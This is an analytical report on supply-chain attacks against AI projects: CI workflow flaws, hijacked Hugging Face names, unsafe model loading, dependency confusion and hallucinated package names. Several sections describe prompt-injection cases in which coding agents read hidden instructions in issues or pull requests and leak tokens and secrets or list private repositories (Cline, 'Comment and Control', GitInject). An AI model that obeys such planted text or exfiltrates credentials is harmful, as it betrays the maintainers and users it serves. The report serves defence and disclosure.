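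Khan and Stawinski reported what they found. According to Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, somebody used workflow weaknesses in December 2024 to attack users of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package that had almost 60 million downloads by then.

One of Ultralytics' own actions, kept in a separate public repository, inserted branch names into commands. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the report of the flaw to 14 August 2024. The maintainers patched it, but the security company StepSecurity found that the flaw was back in the code by 24 August. By December, an attacker could read about the original flaw, see the same mistake in the current code, and find a workflow that used the action with a privileged trigger. It isn't known how the attacker found the project.

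On 4 December a GitHub user opened two draft pull requests to Ultralytics with commands hidden in the branch names. Ultralytics had 11 workflows that ran tens of jobs an hour, and Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* suggests that this volume of activity helped the attack go unnoticed. The attacker altered the build cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps from one run to speed up the next. When the release workflow loaded those files, it built a malicious package from clean source code. One malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, and its replacement, also malicious, stayed for about one hour.

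Three days later the attacker published two more versions directly, using a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have been left over from before the project moved to Trusted Publishing. An outsider could see from the public record that Ultralytics had adopted this safer method, but not that the token still worked.

### How common the weaknesses are in AI projects

The security company Mitiga looked for these weaknesses in 10,000 public AI repositories. It selected them by topic labels, such as "pytorch" or "llm", which maintainers add to help people find their work. Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 70% of the repositories had at least one workflow with a problem Mitiga rated critical or high. An attacker can use the same labels to find targets, and automated campaigns such as hackerbot-claw and prt-scan have already searched for weak workflows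 in bulk.

| Weakness | Share of repositories in Mitiga's scan | What else an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Actions not pinned to a fingerprint | 68.4% | Control of one of those actions |
| Token with more permissions than the job needs | 42.7% | A way to take over the job |
| Outsiders' text inserted into commands | 34.1% | A trigger that outsiders can set off, and something useful within the job's reach |
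| Unsafe use of privileged triggers | 27.2% | Often only a pull request |
| Secrets written in the file, printed in logs or passed to untrusted actions | 22.8% | A secret that still works, or control of the action that receives it |

Mitiga doesn't explain how it rated each weakness. If it counts unpinned actions as high severity, they alone could account for almost all of the 70%. An outsider can't exploit an unpinned action without first compromising someone else's project, so the 27.2% with unsafe triggers is a better guide to how many projects a stranger might attack directly. Mitiga writes that a single malicious pull request would be enough "in many cases", but gives no number.

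Mitiga didn't scan other kinds of software for comparison, so its figures can't show that AI developers are more careless than others. Labels are voluntary, and a student's abandoned exercise can carry the same label as a library with a million users. Mitiga also gives no figure for long-lived runners, the weakness that exposed PyTorch.

Mitiga used static analysis, meaning a program read the workflow files without running them. This method can find a dangerous combination of settings but often can't show whether an attack would succeed, so it can overstate the danger. The rule on who needs approval and the token's default permissions are stored outside the file. A secret named in the file may have expired, and a workflow that looks dangerous may have failed on every run for a year.

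It can also miss flaws. The flaw in Ultralytics was inside an action in another repository, so a program that read only the workflow would have found an ordinary call to that action. A patient attacker can find some of the missing information, as Khan and Stawinski did when they worked out PyTorch's approval rule from old pull requests.

### Coding agents that read strangers' text

Many projects now run coding agents in their workflows to review pull requests or sort issues (the bug reports and questions that users post on a project's page). The agent has to read what strangers write and may follow instructions it finds there, which is called prompt injection. Prompt injection can work with ordinary sentences, whereas inserting a command through a branch name takes special characters in the right place.

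Suppose Ilse sets up an agent to label new issues. Her workflow file shows that any new issue starts a run, and it lists the tools the agent may use and the name of the secret that holds the model's API key. It also contains the agent's prompt and shows where the workflow inserts the issue's title. An attacker can read all of this, including any instruction to ignore suspicious requests, and write a title that fits the surrounding text.

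Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (*GHAgentCI*, 2026) built a program that finds such agents in workflow files. It looks for actions made for a particular agent, commands that start an agent, a reserved file name, and a header that GitHub's own tool for agent workflows adds to the files it generates. They searched about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found that 6,345 had used an agent in a workflow at some point. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones.

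Some of these signs are much more reliable than others. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they confirmed 96% of the matches based on an agent's own action, but only 43% of those based on weak evidence alone, such as the name of a model provider's key. Such a key may belong to an ordinary program that sends text to a model, so an attacker who searched only for key names would waste a lot of time.

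Maintainers seem to know that they should control who can start an agent, since 85% of workflows that respond to issues or comments restricted this. They paid less attention to limiting the damage if somebody gets through, since only 19% declared what the token may do, and 24% of the agent actions were pinned. The pull_request_target trigger can expose secrets to forks, yet only 55% of the 327 agent workflows that used it restricted who could start them. Ogenrwot and colleagues caution that their program infers these restrictions from the files, so the figures don't establish whether any particular project is secure.

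In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced how text from issues, comments and pull requests moved through 13,392 workflows that used AI actions. In 881 of them, an outsider's text could reach a model and then affect something important. Of those, 362 had a restriction that kept outsiders from starting a run. The researchers read the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable.

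These 496 are about 3.7% of the workflows, far below Mitiga's 70%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies looked for different weaknesses in different samples, but Wang's study shows how much a count can fall when researchers check who can start the run. One existing scanner with simpler rules raised 2,079 alerts on the same files but found only 78 of the 496. The researchers judged the 496 exploitable by reading the files and didn't attack the projects to confirm it.

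In most of the 496 cases, the attacker would influence a script through a model's output rather than take over the agent directly. For example, Ilse's workflow might ask a model to suggest a label and then have an ordinary script apply it. If the script uses the model's answer without checking it, an attacker who can influence the answer can influence the script, even though the model has no tools. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in 419 cases and direct control of an agent in 103, with some overlap. In 86.5% of cases, the outsider's text came from an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account can usually open.

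Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions that Wang and colleagues examined had a built-in setting for who may start them. Of the exploitable workflows, 79% used the same general-purpose action, which sends text to a model and has no such setting. These findings are consistent with the 85% in Ogenrwot and colleagues' study, because the most popular coding-agent actions are among the 21 and that study excluded general AI actions from its counts.

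Many of the flaws were still open to attack when the researchers wrote. Others had already reported 153 of the 496, but the maintainers hadn't fixed them. The researchers prioritized 187 of the remaining 343 that looked active, but they could find no private way to report a flaw for 102 of those. By the time of writing, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24.

### Cline: from an issue title to a release key

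Cline is an open-source coding agent made by a company of the same name. On 21 December 2025, the company added a workflow in which another agent, Claude, read each new issue and replied. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the machine running it. The company compares this to giving every GitHub user the same access as Claude.

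All of that was in the public file. The file also showed that the token could read the code and write to issues but could not push changes, which seemed to offer some protection. Khan's *Clinejection* shows how an attacker could get around this limit. Another public file showed that Cline's nightly release workflow, which held the publishing keys, loaded files from a cache that the issue workflow could also access. An attacker who controlled Claude could put altered files in the cache and wait for the nightly release to load them, much as the Ultralytics attacker had done.

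Those keys were for test versions, but the extension marketplaces tie a key to a publisher, and their public listings showed that one publisher released both the test version and the version most people used. An outsider who read two workflow files and some listings could trace a path from an issue title to software with about five million installations. Khan confirmed the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the commands in every attempt.

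Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success, before publishing it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its keys, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool using the token that should have been deleted. This version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers, and was available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code in it and no unauthorised change to its repository.

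*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test of the flaw and used it before Khan had announced anything. The dates fit, since Khan had noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the attack only to an unknown actor. If the investigation is right, the attacker didn't have to search for weak workflows, because a researcher had left a working example in public.

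### "Comment and Control"

Cline's settings were unusually permissive, but agents with narrower jobs have also leaked secrets. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

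ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, in which each attack follows the same sequence. The attacker writes instructions in a pull request or an issue. The agent reads them while doing its normal work, collects secrets from the machine it runs on, and publishes them in a comment, a log or a commit. The attacker needs no server of their own, because both the instructions and the stolen secrets pass through GitHub.

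Opening a pull request or posting an issue could be enough to start Claude or Gemini, but a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot before it would start. Guan put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer would see only a harmless request. GitHub had given Copilot three extra protections against the theft of secrets, and Guan got past all of them.

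The companies paid Guan between $100 and $1,337 for each report. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the commands involved, but said its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan argues that blocking single commands won't work because attackers can read the same secrets in other ways. He recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires.

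These demonstrations don't show how many projects an attacker could compromise this way. An outsider's pull request is dangerous mainly where maintainers have chosen a trigger that gives secrets to runs from forks, and an attacker can see that choice in the workflow file. The usual limit on forks' access to secrets doesn't cover issues, because a workflow that responds to an issue runs in the project's own repository.

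Small differences in configuration can determine whether an attack succeeds. *GitInject* (2026) tested one attack on several agents that review pull requests. When a workflow fetches a project's files, it normally saves the run's token on the machine. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex read the saved token and leaked it in a comment. The same text failed against an agent based on Claude. A set-up based on Gemini was never at risk from this attack, because its workflow was set not to save the token.

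Outsiders can see from the file whether the token will be on the machine, but they have to test whether the model will follow their instructions. Khan showed with Cline that they can run the test on a copy of the repository, where the maintainers won't see it.

Attackers can also try to use an agent for reconnaissance. *GitInject* describes an issue, worded as a routine diagnostic request, that tells an agent to reply with a list of the private repositories it can see. If the agent complies, the attacker learns the names of projects that no search of public code would find.

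## Models and packages whose names an outsider can take over

An attacker can also reach a project's users without touching its accounts or workflows. Most AI projects download models and packages, so their code contains the names of these downloads and often of the accounts that published them. In a public repository, anyone can read these names and check who owns them. If a name has no owner, an attacker can register it, upload their own file and wait for the project to download it.

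Suppose Scrivenet's training script starts from a base model that a university lab published on Hugging Face as InkLab/line-reader. Ilse chose it because she trusted the lab, but the script downloads whatever is at that address.

### When a model's owner leaves

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone can register the namespace of a deleted Hugging Face account. They describe two ways this can happen to a model that people still use.

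In the first case, the owner deletes the account, and the model is deleted too. If InkLab did this, Ilse's script would stop with an error the next time it tried to download the model. She might then look for a replacement. But if an attacker registered the name InkLab and uploaded a model called line-reader, the script would start working again, and she might assume that Hugging Face had fixed a temporary fault. If nobody ran the script between the deletion and the attacker's upload, the error would never appear.

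In the second, the owner transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, as InkLab might if it joined a larger institute. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so Ilse's script keeps working and she has no reason to change it. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the script fetches the attacker's model. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* suggests that this version may draw less suspicion because users like Ilse never see an error.

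An outsider can recognise both situations without special access. A deleted model's page returns an error. If a model has been transferred, its old address leads to a different owner and the old owner's profile is missing. Ilse could make the same checks, but she would have to think of doing so while everything still worked.

### Demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's clouds

Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI models, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models. Google puts a green check mark on those it has verified can run there. Saraf and Balassiano compared Google's list with Hugging Face and found several verified models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that would open a connection back to their computer. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that hosted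 the model, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

They did the same on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and obtained the permissions of the machine running the model. An attacker could have used those permissions to gain initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers later removed the hidden code from both models.

Customers of these services could have received a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face. The same applies to users of other sites that copy its catalogue. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several models with reusable names at the time.

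Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and prevents customers from deploying them to Vertex AI. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that they also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but mentions a fix only at Google.

### How the researchers found exposed projects

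Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub for open-source code that downloads models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each author's account still existed. If it didn't, they checked whether somebody else could register it. An attacker could do the same, since every step uses public information.

The researchers found thousands of exposed repositories, including several well-known ones. They don't give an exact number or say how many repositories they searched, so the proportion exposed can't be calculated. They also found reusable names in documentation, example notebooks and default settings. These names can do harm only if someone runs the example or keeps the default model, so the number of projects that would fetch an attacker's model in ordinary use may be smaller than the number exposed. The researchers describe their own demonstrations and don't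 report any criminal attacks using this method.

### What has changed since

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced any change to its rules on reusing names. Its *Repository Settings* page explained in March 2025 who could rename or transfer a repository, but not what happened to the old name. In *How to change your username*, a discussion on the company's forum, a user wrote in July 2026 that they had searched the public documentation and couldn't tell whether Hugging Face reserves an organisation's old name after a rename, or for how long. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules without publishing them, but maintainers can't rely on that.

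In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) introduced a way to publish models from workflows without a stored token, much like PyPI's Trusted Publishing. This method doesn't protect a name after its owner has left.

When a user renames a GitHub account, GitHub permanently retires the old names of any public container images with more than 5,000 downloads. Ordinary account names, however, can be reused. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) notes that GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. The researchers examined websites that list MCP servers and link to their GitHub repositories, and found 304 renamed accounts whose old names an attacker could claim. If an attacker claimed one, anyone who followed the old link would get the attacker's server.

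Apps on Hugging Face have a related weakness. An app's web address joins the account name and the app name with a hyphen, and both names may contain hyphens. After an owner deletes an app, an attacker may be able to recreate its address from a different account name and app name. Gu and colleagues counted 5,069 deleted apps in 30 days in spring 2025. They found nine outside websites that still displayed deleted apps an attacker could replace this way, and consider nine a minimum.

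### A name alone and a name with a version

If Ilse gives only the name of InkLab's model, the script downloads the latest files at that address. She can also add the fingerprint of a commit, which pins the model to that exact version.

Suppose an attacker owns the name InkLab and has uploaded a replacement model. If Ilse's code specifies the model only by name, her next training run will start from the attacker's version. She may notice nothing, or only that Scrivenet has become slightly worse at reading some forms. The clinics then receive the new weights under Scrivenet's name.

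If the script specifies the fingerprint, it requests a commit that the attacker's repository doesn't contain, so the download fails and Ilse finds out that something has changed. The attacker could prevent the error by copying the lab's entire history into the new repository. But a fingerprint depends on the commit's content, so the script would then fetch the lab's original files. Ilse would be safe in either case, provided the version she first chose was sound.

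An attacker can see in the code which kind of reference a project uses. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications with at least 100 GitHub stars that use models from Hugging Face or the smaller PyTorch Hub. Only 47 of them (12%) specified a model version. That count includes movable version labels, so it may overstate how many were safe. The code dates from February 2024, and practice may have improved since.

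In 59% of the applications, the models' names appeared only in the source code, not in the documentation or configuration files. A company that reviews only its list of packages could therefore depend on a model it hasn't recorded, and an attacker who searches the code would find it.

### What the loading code reveals

An attacker can also see in the code how a project loads a model, which affects what they gain by replacing it. Pickle files can run programs when loaded, but SafeTensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the model's weights, so an attacker can't put a program in the file.

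In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and more than a fifth offered their models only in that format. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising. Owners who convert a model to SafeTensors often keep the pickle file so that older software still works.

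A project can reduce the danger with a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch made its restricted loader the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues then examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off so their users can load such models. An attacker who reads such a library's code would know that a malicious pickle file could run on its users' machines.

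Without the restriction, users depend on scanners that look for a list of forbidden functions. An attacker can avoid those functions or call them indirectly. Kellas and colleagues used both methods to get two models with hidden malicious code past two leading scanners.

Models with an unusual design may need their own Python code, which their authors publish alongside the weights. Hugging Face's main library runs this code only if the user turns on a second setting, trust_remote_code. The code then has the same access as any other program the user starts. If Ilse turns the setting on for InkLab's model, whoever controls that address can run code on her training machine, even if the weights are in SafeTensors.

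*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 4.65% on ModelScope, another model hub. These shares are small, but the number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code grew from dozens a month in late 2022 to several thousand a month at the peak in 2025. The researchers counted models that come with code, and didn't measure how many projects permit that code to run. They identified some of the models by file names alone, so a few may not need the setting that permits it.

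Siddiq and colleagues ran several security scanners on this code. Most of the warnings from one scanner concerned minor programming habits. Among the warnings it rated medium, the most common was for unsafe downloads from Hugging Face, with 3,803 on that hub. A model's code may therefore fetch other files from addresses that the project's maintainers have never checked. If Ilse allows InkLab's code to run, she also depends on whoever owns any names that code refers to.

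Attackers upload malicious models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tested a tool for detecting them and reported the real examples to Hugging Face. One connected to a server on Amazon's cloud, which let someone else control the machine running it. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

The table shows what an attacker who had claimed InkLab's name could expect, judging by Scrivenet's public script.

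| How the script loads InkLab's model | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Name alone, pickle file, restricted loader turned off | Run a program on any machine that loads the model |
| Name alone, any format, model's own code permitted | Run a program on any machine that loads the model |
| Name alone, SafeTensors only, model's own code not permitted | Change how Scrivenet reads forms, but not run a program by this route |
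| Name and fingerprint of a commit | Cause an error at most |

The third case could still be serious. A clinic might not notice for some time that Scrivenet had begun to misread one digit in a patient's dose.

### Internal package names in public files

A package is a program, unlike a file of weights, so whoever controls its name can usually run code on the machines of people who install and use it. Companies often write packages for their own use and keep them on a private index. They may never register the same names on a public index.

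In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how dangerous this could be. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), Birsan noticed that one of PayPal's public projects listed some dependencies that didn't exist on npm. PayPal had created them for internal use. Birsan wondered which package an installer would choose if somebody uploaded one to npm under the same name.

When a public package had the same name as a private one, the installer often chose the public one. Willison (2021) explains that pip, the standard Python installer, can be set to check a private index as well as PyPI. It then installs whichever package has the higher version number, so an attacker can give the malicious package a very high number. Birsan called this dependency confusion.

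MacRumors (2021) reported that Birsan got into the systems of more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla, by uploading packages under names the companies used internally. The companies' own software installed the packages automatically, so Birsan didn't have to trick anyone. AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack* reports that several machines on Apple's internal network downloaded the code. The companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in rewards.

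In PayPal's case, reconnaissance meant reading a public list and checking its names against a public index. A secret scanner is unlikely to flag an internal package name, because nobody can log in with it. Maintainers may also see no reason to hide one. Scrivenet's company could expose such a name by publishing a script originally written for its private systems without changing the list of dependencies.

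### The PyTorch nightly incident

Dependency confusion affected PyTorch, a major AI project, in December 2022. PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds, which contain the latest unfinished changes, on its own index. These builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch also kept there. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI.

According to PyTorch, pip installed the malicious package because PyPI took precedence over PyTorch's own index. This affected people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the stable releases.

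The malicious program collected details about the machine, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers. It also took environment variables, which often include passwords and tokens. It ran only when a program loaded the triton component, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed the malicious program may not have had any data stolen.

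Wiz (2022) reports that the creator of the PyPI package denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. Neither account explains how the creator found the name, but PyTorch distributed its own package openly, so anyone could have searched PyPI for the name beforehand and seen that it was free. PyTorch replaced the dependency with one called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

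### Package names that AI models invent

AI models that write code sometimes recommend packages that have never existed. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for a developer to follow the recommendation. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

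An attacker can collect the names of nonexistent packages that models recommend by asking models the kinds of questions developers ask. The attacker may also find these names in public code. If a developer commits a model-written list of dependencies that includes a nonexistent package, the list reveals both the name and the fact that at least one project will try to install it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. An earlier study used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the others. Developers now have stronger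 models than these five, and Churilov didn't test coding agents that can look up a package before recommending it, so the rates in current use may be lower.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. An attacker can't register some of the names, because an organisation owns their namespace or PyPI prohibits them. Just over half differ from a real package's name by a single character.

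Attackers don't seem to be claiming invented names in large numbers. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the packages was malicious. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

Churilov had also published the list of shared names by accident, and it stayed online for those six months. People registered names on the list no more often than other invented names. The comparison could only have detected a large effect, so publishing the list may still have led to a few more registrations. An attacker wouldn't need the list, since Churilov estimates that producing a similar one would cost about $1,160 in fees to model providers.

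At least 23 of the packages that the models recommended had once contained malware, which PyPI or npm had since removed. An attacker might want these names in particular, because models still recommend them to developers. The registries can prevent takeovers by keeping the names out of use, as npm had done with 13 of them.

Smaller models that run on a developer's own computer may be less reliable. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested several and flagged 179 of their 823 package recommendations as suspicious. About half of the 179 didn't exist, roughly 11% of all recommendations and more than twice Churilov's highest rate. The two studies' questions differed, so the comparison is only rough.

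The other half existed on PyPI, but the information published with them looked suspicious. The paper describes them as squatters' packages or poor imitations of better-known ones. Some are probably harmless, and the paper attributes one to Mozilla. A malicious package in this group would be harder to notice than an invented name, because pip reports an error when a package doesn't exist but installs an imitation normally.

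## How an attacker chooses one project and works back through its dependencies

An attacker who claims an abandoned name reaches whichever users still download from it. To reach a particular project, an attacker can read its public files, list the outside code it runs, and look for a way into any project that supplies that code. The best-documented targeted attack on an AI project, in March 2025, was aimed at agentkit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out blockchain transactions.

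*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami et al.) uses GitHub's records and conversations with maintainers to trace the attack to its start more than three months earlier, in a project unrelated to AI or cryptocurrency.

### From SpotBugs to agentkit

On 28 November 2024, a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs, got around a problem with a workflow in one of the project's smaller repositories by giving the workflow a personal access token. Such a token acts on behalf of one person's account. The workflow used pull_request_target, the trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. Eight days later, an attacker opened a pull request that altered a script the workflow ran, and stole the token.

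The attacker then seems to have done nothing with the token for three months. On 11 March 2025, the attacker used it to invite a throwaway account to SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch containing a malicious workflow and deleted it within a second. GitHub had already started the workflow, which collected all the repository's secrets. One was the token of a second maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a set of tools for automated code review. The attacker could use this token to change both projects.

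The same afternoon, another throwaway account forked two reviewdog repositories and made 28 commits in them to test versions of the malicious code. A fork's commits can be accessed through the original repository, so the attacker could point reviewdog's version label at one of them. For almost two hours that evening, anyone who used version "v1" of reviewdog's setup action ran the attacker's code. The attacker then moved the label back to the clean version.

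One project that ran it was tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a change affects. The attacker's code stole a token that let the attacker change this action too.

On 12 March, a third throwaway account forked three Coinbase repositories within four minutes, but changed only its fork of agentkit. It edited a workflow there and opened pull requests within that fork, so the tests didn't appear among agentkit's own pull requests. It also forked changed-files and practised creating and deleting two version labels, including v39, which agentkit's workflow used. A fourth account forked agentkit the next day and made more test commits.

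At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's workflow ran a version of changed-files that the attacker had written specifically for Coinbase. This version leaked a token with write access to agentkit's repository. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, and a maintainer deleted the workflow at 16:37. Twenty minutes later, the attacker pointed all of changed-files' version labels to code that printed users' secrets in their workflow logs.

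Coinbase told the researchers that the attack had damaged neither agentkit nor any other Coinbase asset. The attacker had a token for the repository but never managed to use Coinbase's secrets or publish a package. The later, wider attack exposed more than 23,000 repositories that used changed-files. The security company Endor Labs counted about 218 repositories that leaked secrets, roughly 1% of those exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

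### Following the chain in public files

An outsider who started from agentkit could have found most of this path by reading.

| Repository, from agentkit backwards | What an outsider could read | What an outsider could only guess |
|---|---|---|
| tj-actions/changed-files | agentkit's workflow file referred to it by a movable version label | Nothing important |
| tj-actions/eslint-changed-files | A workflow in changed-files used it | Which secrets that workflow could reach |
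| reviewdog/action-setup | The eslint action's own files referred to it | Nothing important |
| spotbugs/spotbugs | The same person contributed to SpotBugs and reviewdog | Whether SpotBugs stored a token that also worked for reviewdog |
| spotbugs/sonar-findbugs | A workflow combined a privileged trigger with a newly added secret | Whether that secret opened other repositories |

A program could follow the first three steps, because each project's files contain the name of the next. The last two steps depend on people who worked on more than one repository. SpotBugs, a Java tool, supplied no code to agentkit, so even a complete list of agentkit's software dependencies would not have included it. If Coinbase had reviewed every action it used, it might still not have known that a SpotBugs maintainer had just put a token in the wrong place.

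The easiest way in is often several steps from the target because there are so many projects to choose from. Suppose a project relies on 20 others, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The project can reduce this risk by using fewer dependencies or pinning them, but not by guarding its own repository more carefully. A pinned reference to changed-files would have kept the attacker's version out of agentkit.

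An attacker who controls a small action near the start of a dependency chain has many possible targets. Gil and colleagues counted the public repositories that depended on reviewdog's setup action and found 3,047 that used it directly and 159,986 that used actions three levels further along the chain. Both figures are undercounts because the search was incomplete and left out private repositories.

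### Did the attacker start with Coinbase?

Any account of how the attacker found this path is an inference, because Gil and colleagues could see the forks, the test commits, the version labels and the code written for Coinbase, but not what the attacker read.

The attacker can't have found SpotBugs by tracing agentkit's dependencies. Agentkit began using changed-files only on 7 March 2025, so the path from SpotBugs to agentkit didn't exist when the attacker stole the first token in December. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been watching the projects that used changed-files, waiting for a valuable one to appear. The attacker did become active again less than four days after agentkit adopted the action.

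That timing doesn't establish that the attacker chose Coinbase first. More than 23,000 repositories used changed-files, so some well-known company had probably adopted it recently whenever the attacker chose to act. The first recorded sign of interest in Coinbase also dates from 12 March, a day after the attacker compromised reviewdog. The attacker may have gained control of changed-files first and then looked through its users for a good target, rather than working back from Coinbase. The practice on v39 does show that the attacker had read agentkit's workflow file closely by 12 March.

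Gil and colleagues traced the attacker's access to reviewdog back to the token stolen from SpotBugs, correcting an earlier inference. Two weeks before, Khan had suggested that the attacker might have got in because reviewdog automatically invited contributors to join the project and gave them permission to change its repositories. Reviewdog's maintainer had agreed that this was possible.

It is also unclear why an attacker who had worked so quietly then printed secrets in logs, which was bound to attract attention. Omer Gil told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker decided on the wider attack after Coinbase had fixed the problem. The 20-minute gap fits that explanation.

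### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers again used a developer tool to reach an AI project. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the attack on Trivy, the company's security scanner. Attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's workflows in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to move 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's action to malicious commits. They also published a malicious version of the scanner. The altered action stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

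Five days later, attackers published the two malicious versions of LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, lists three causes. LiteLLM's build system installed the Trivy scanner without pinning it, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there. A compromised scanner could therefore read the PyPI token, which it did not need.

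An outsider could have seen at least the first of these. In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) point to the script that installed the newest available Trivy each time it ran, and conclude that the build system downloaded the malicious version automatically.

Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts doubt on that last step. The researchers checked a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March, and every run in the sample had installed the clean version. LiteLLM didn't use Trivy's action either. If Trivy was the source, the researchers think a developer or another build job probably got the malicious scanner some other way, such as a direct download. Logs are better evidence than a script, which shows only what should have happened, but the researchers didn't see every run. Dholakia and Jaff still write that a compromised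 Trivy ran during the scan, and describe this as their current understanding.

The projects' own statements therefore confirm the order of events, but the exact route and the length of the exposure remain uncertain. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked the package, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more accurate because it runs the index.

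### Chosen or merely reached

SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), like Trend Micro, describes LiteLLM as an indirect victim of TeamPCP. That is plausible for the first stage. The attackers altered a scanner that many kinds of projects use, and nobody has reported code in it that checked for LiteLLM, whereas the altered changed-files did check for agentkit. Datadog Security Labs lists the campaign's earlier targets as Trivy, npm packages, Aqua's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. The group seems to have attacked whatever its stolen credentials let it access.

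Boost Security's researchers think TeamPCP had more stolen credentials than it had time to exploit, so it had to choose which to use first. On the morning of the LiteLLM attack, someone boasted in the group's Telegram channel of a "+35k stars github repo". Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, and anyone can see the total.

In the machine-translated interview *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, Yalon asked a member of the group, called T, about the value of stolen credentials over time. T replied that the group prioritises large organisations and credentials that are about to expire. T was speaking only for himself and has reasons to make the group sound methodical, but his answer fits the Telegram message.

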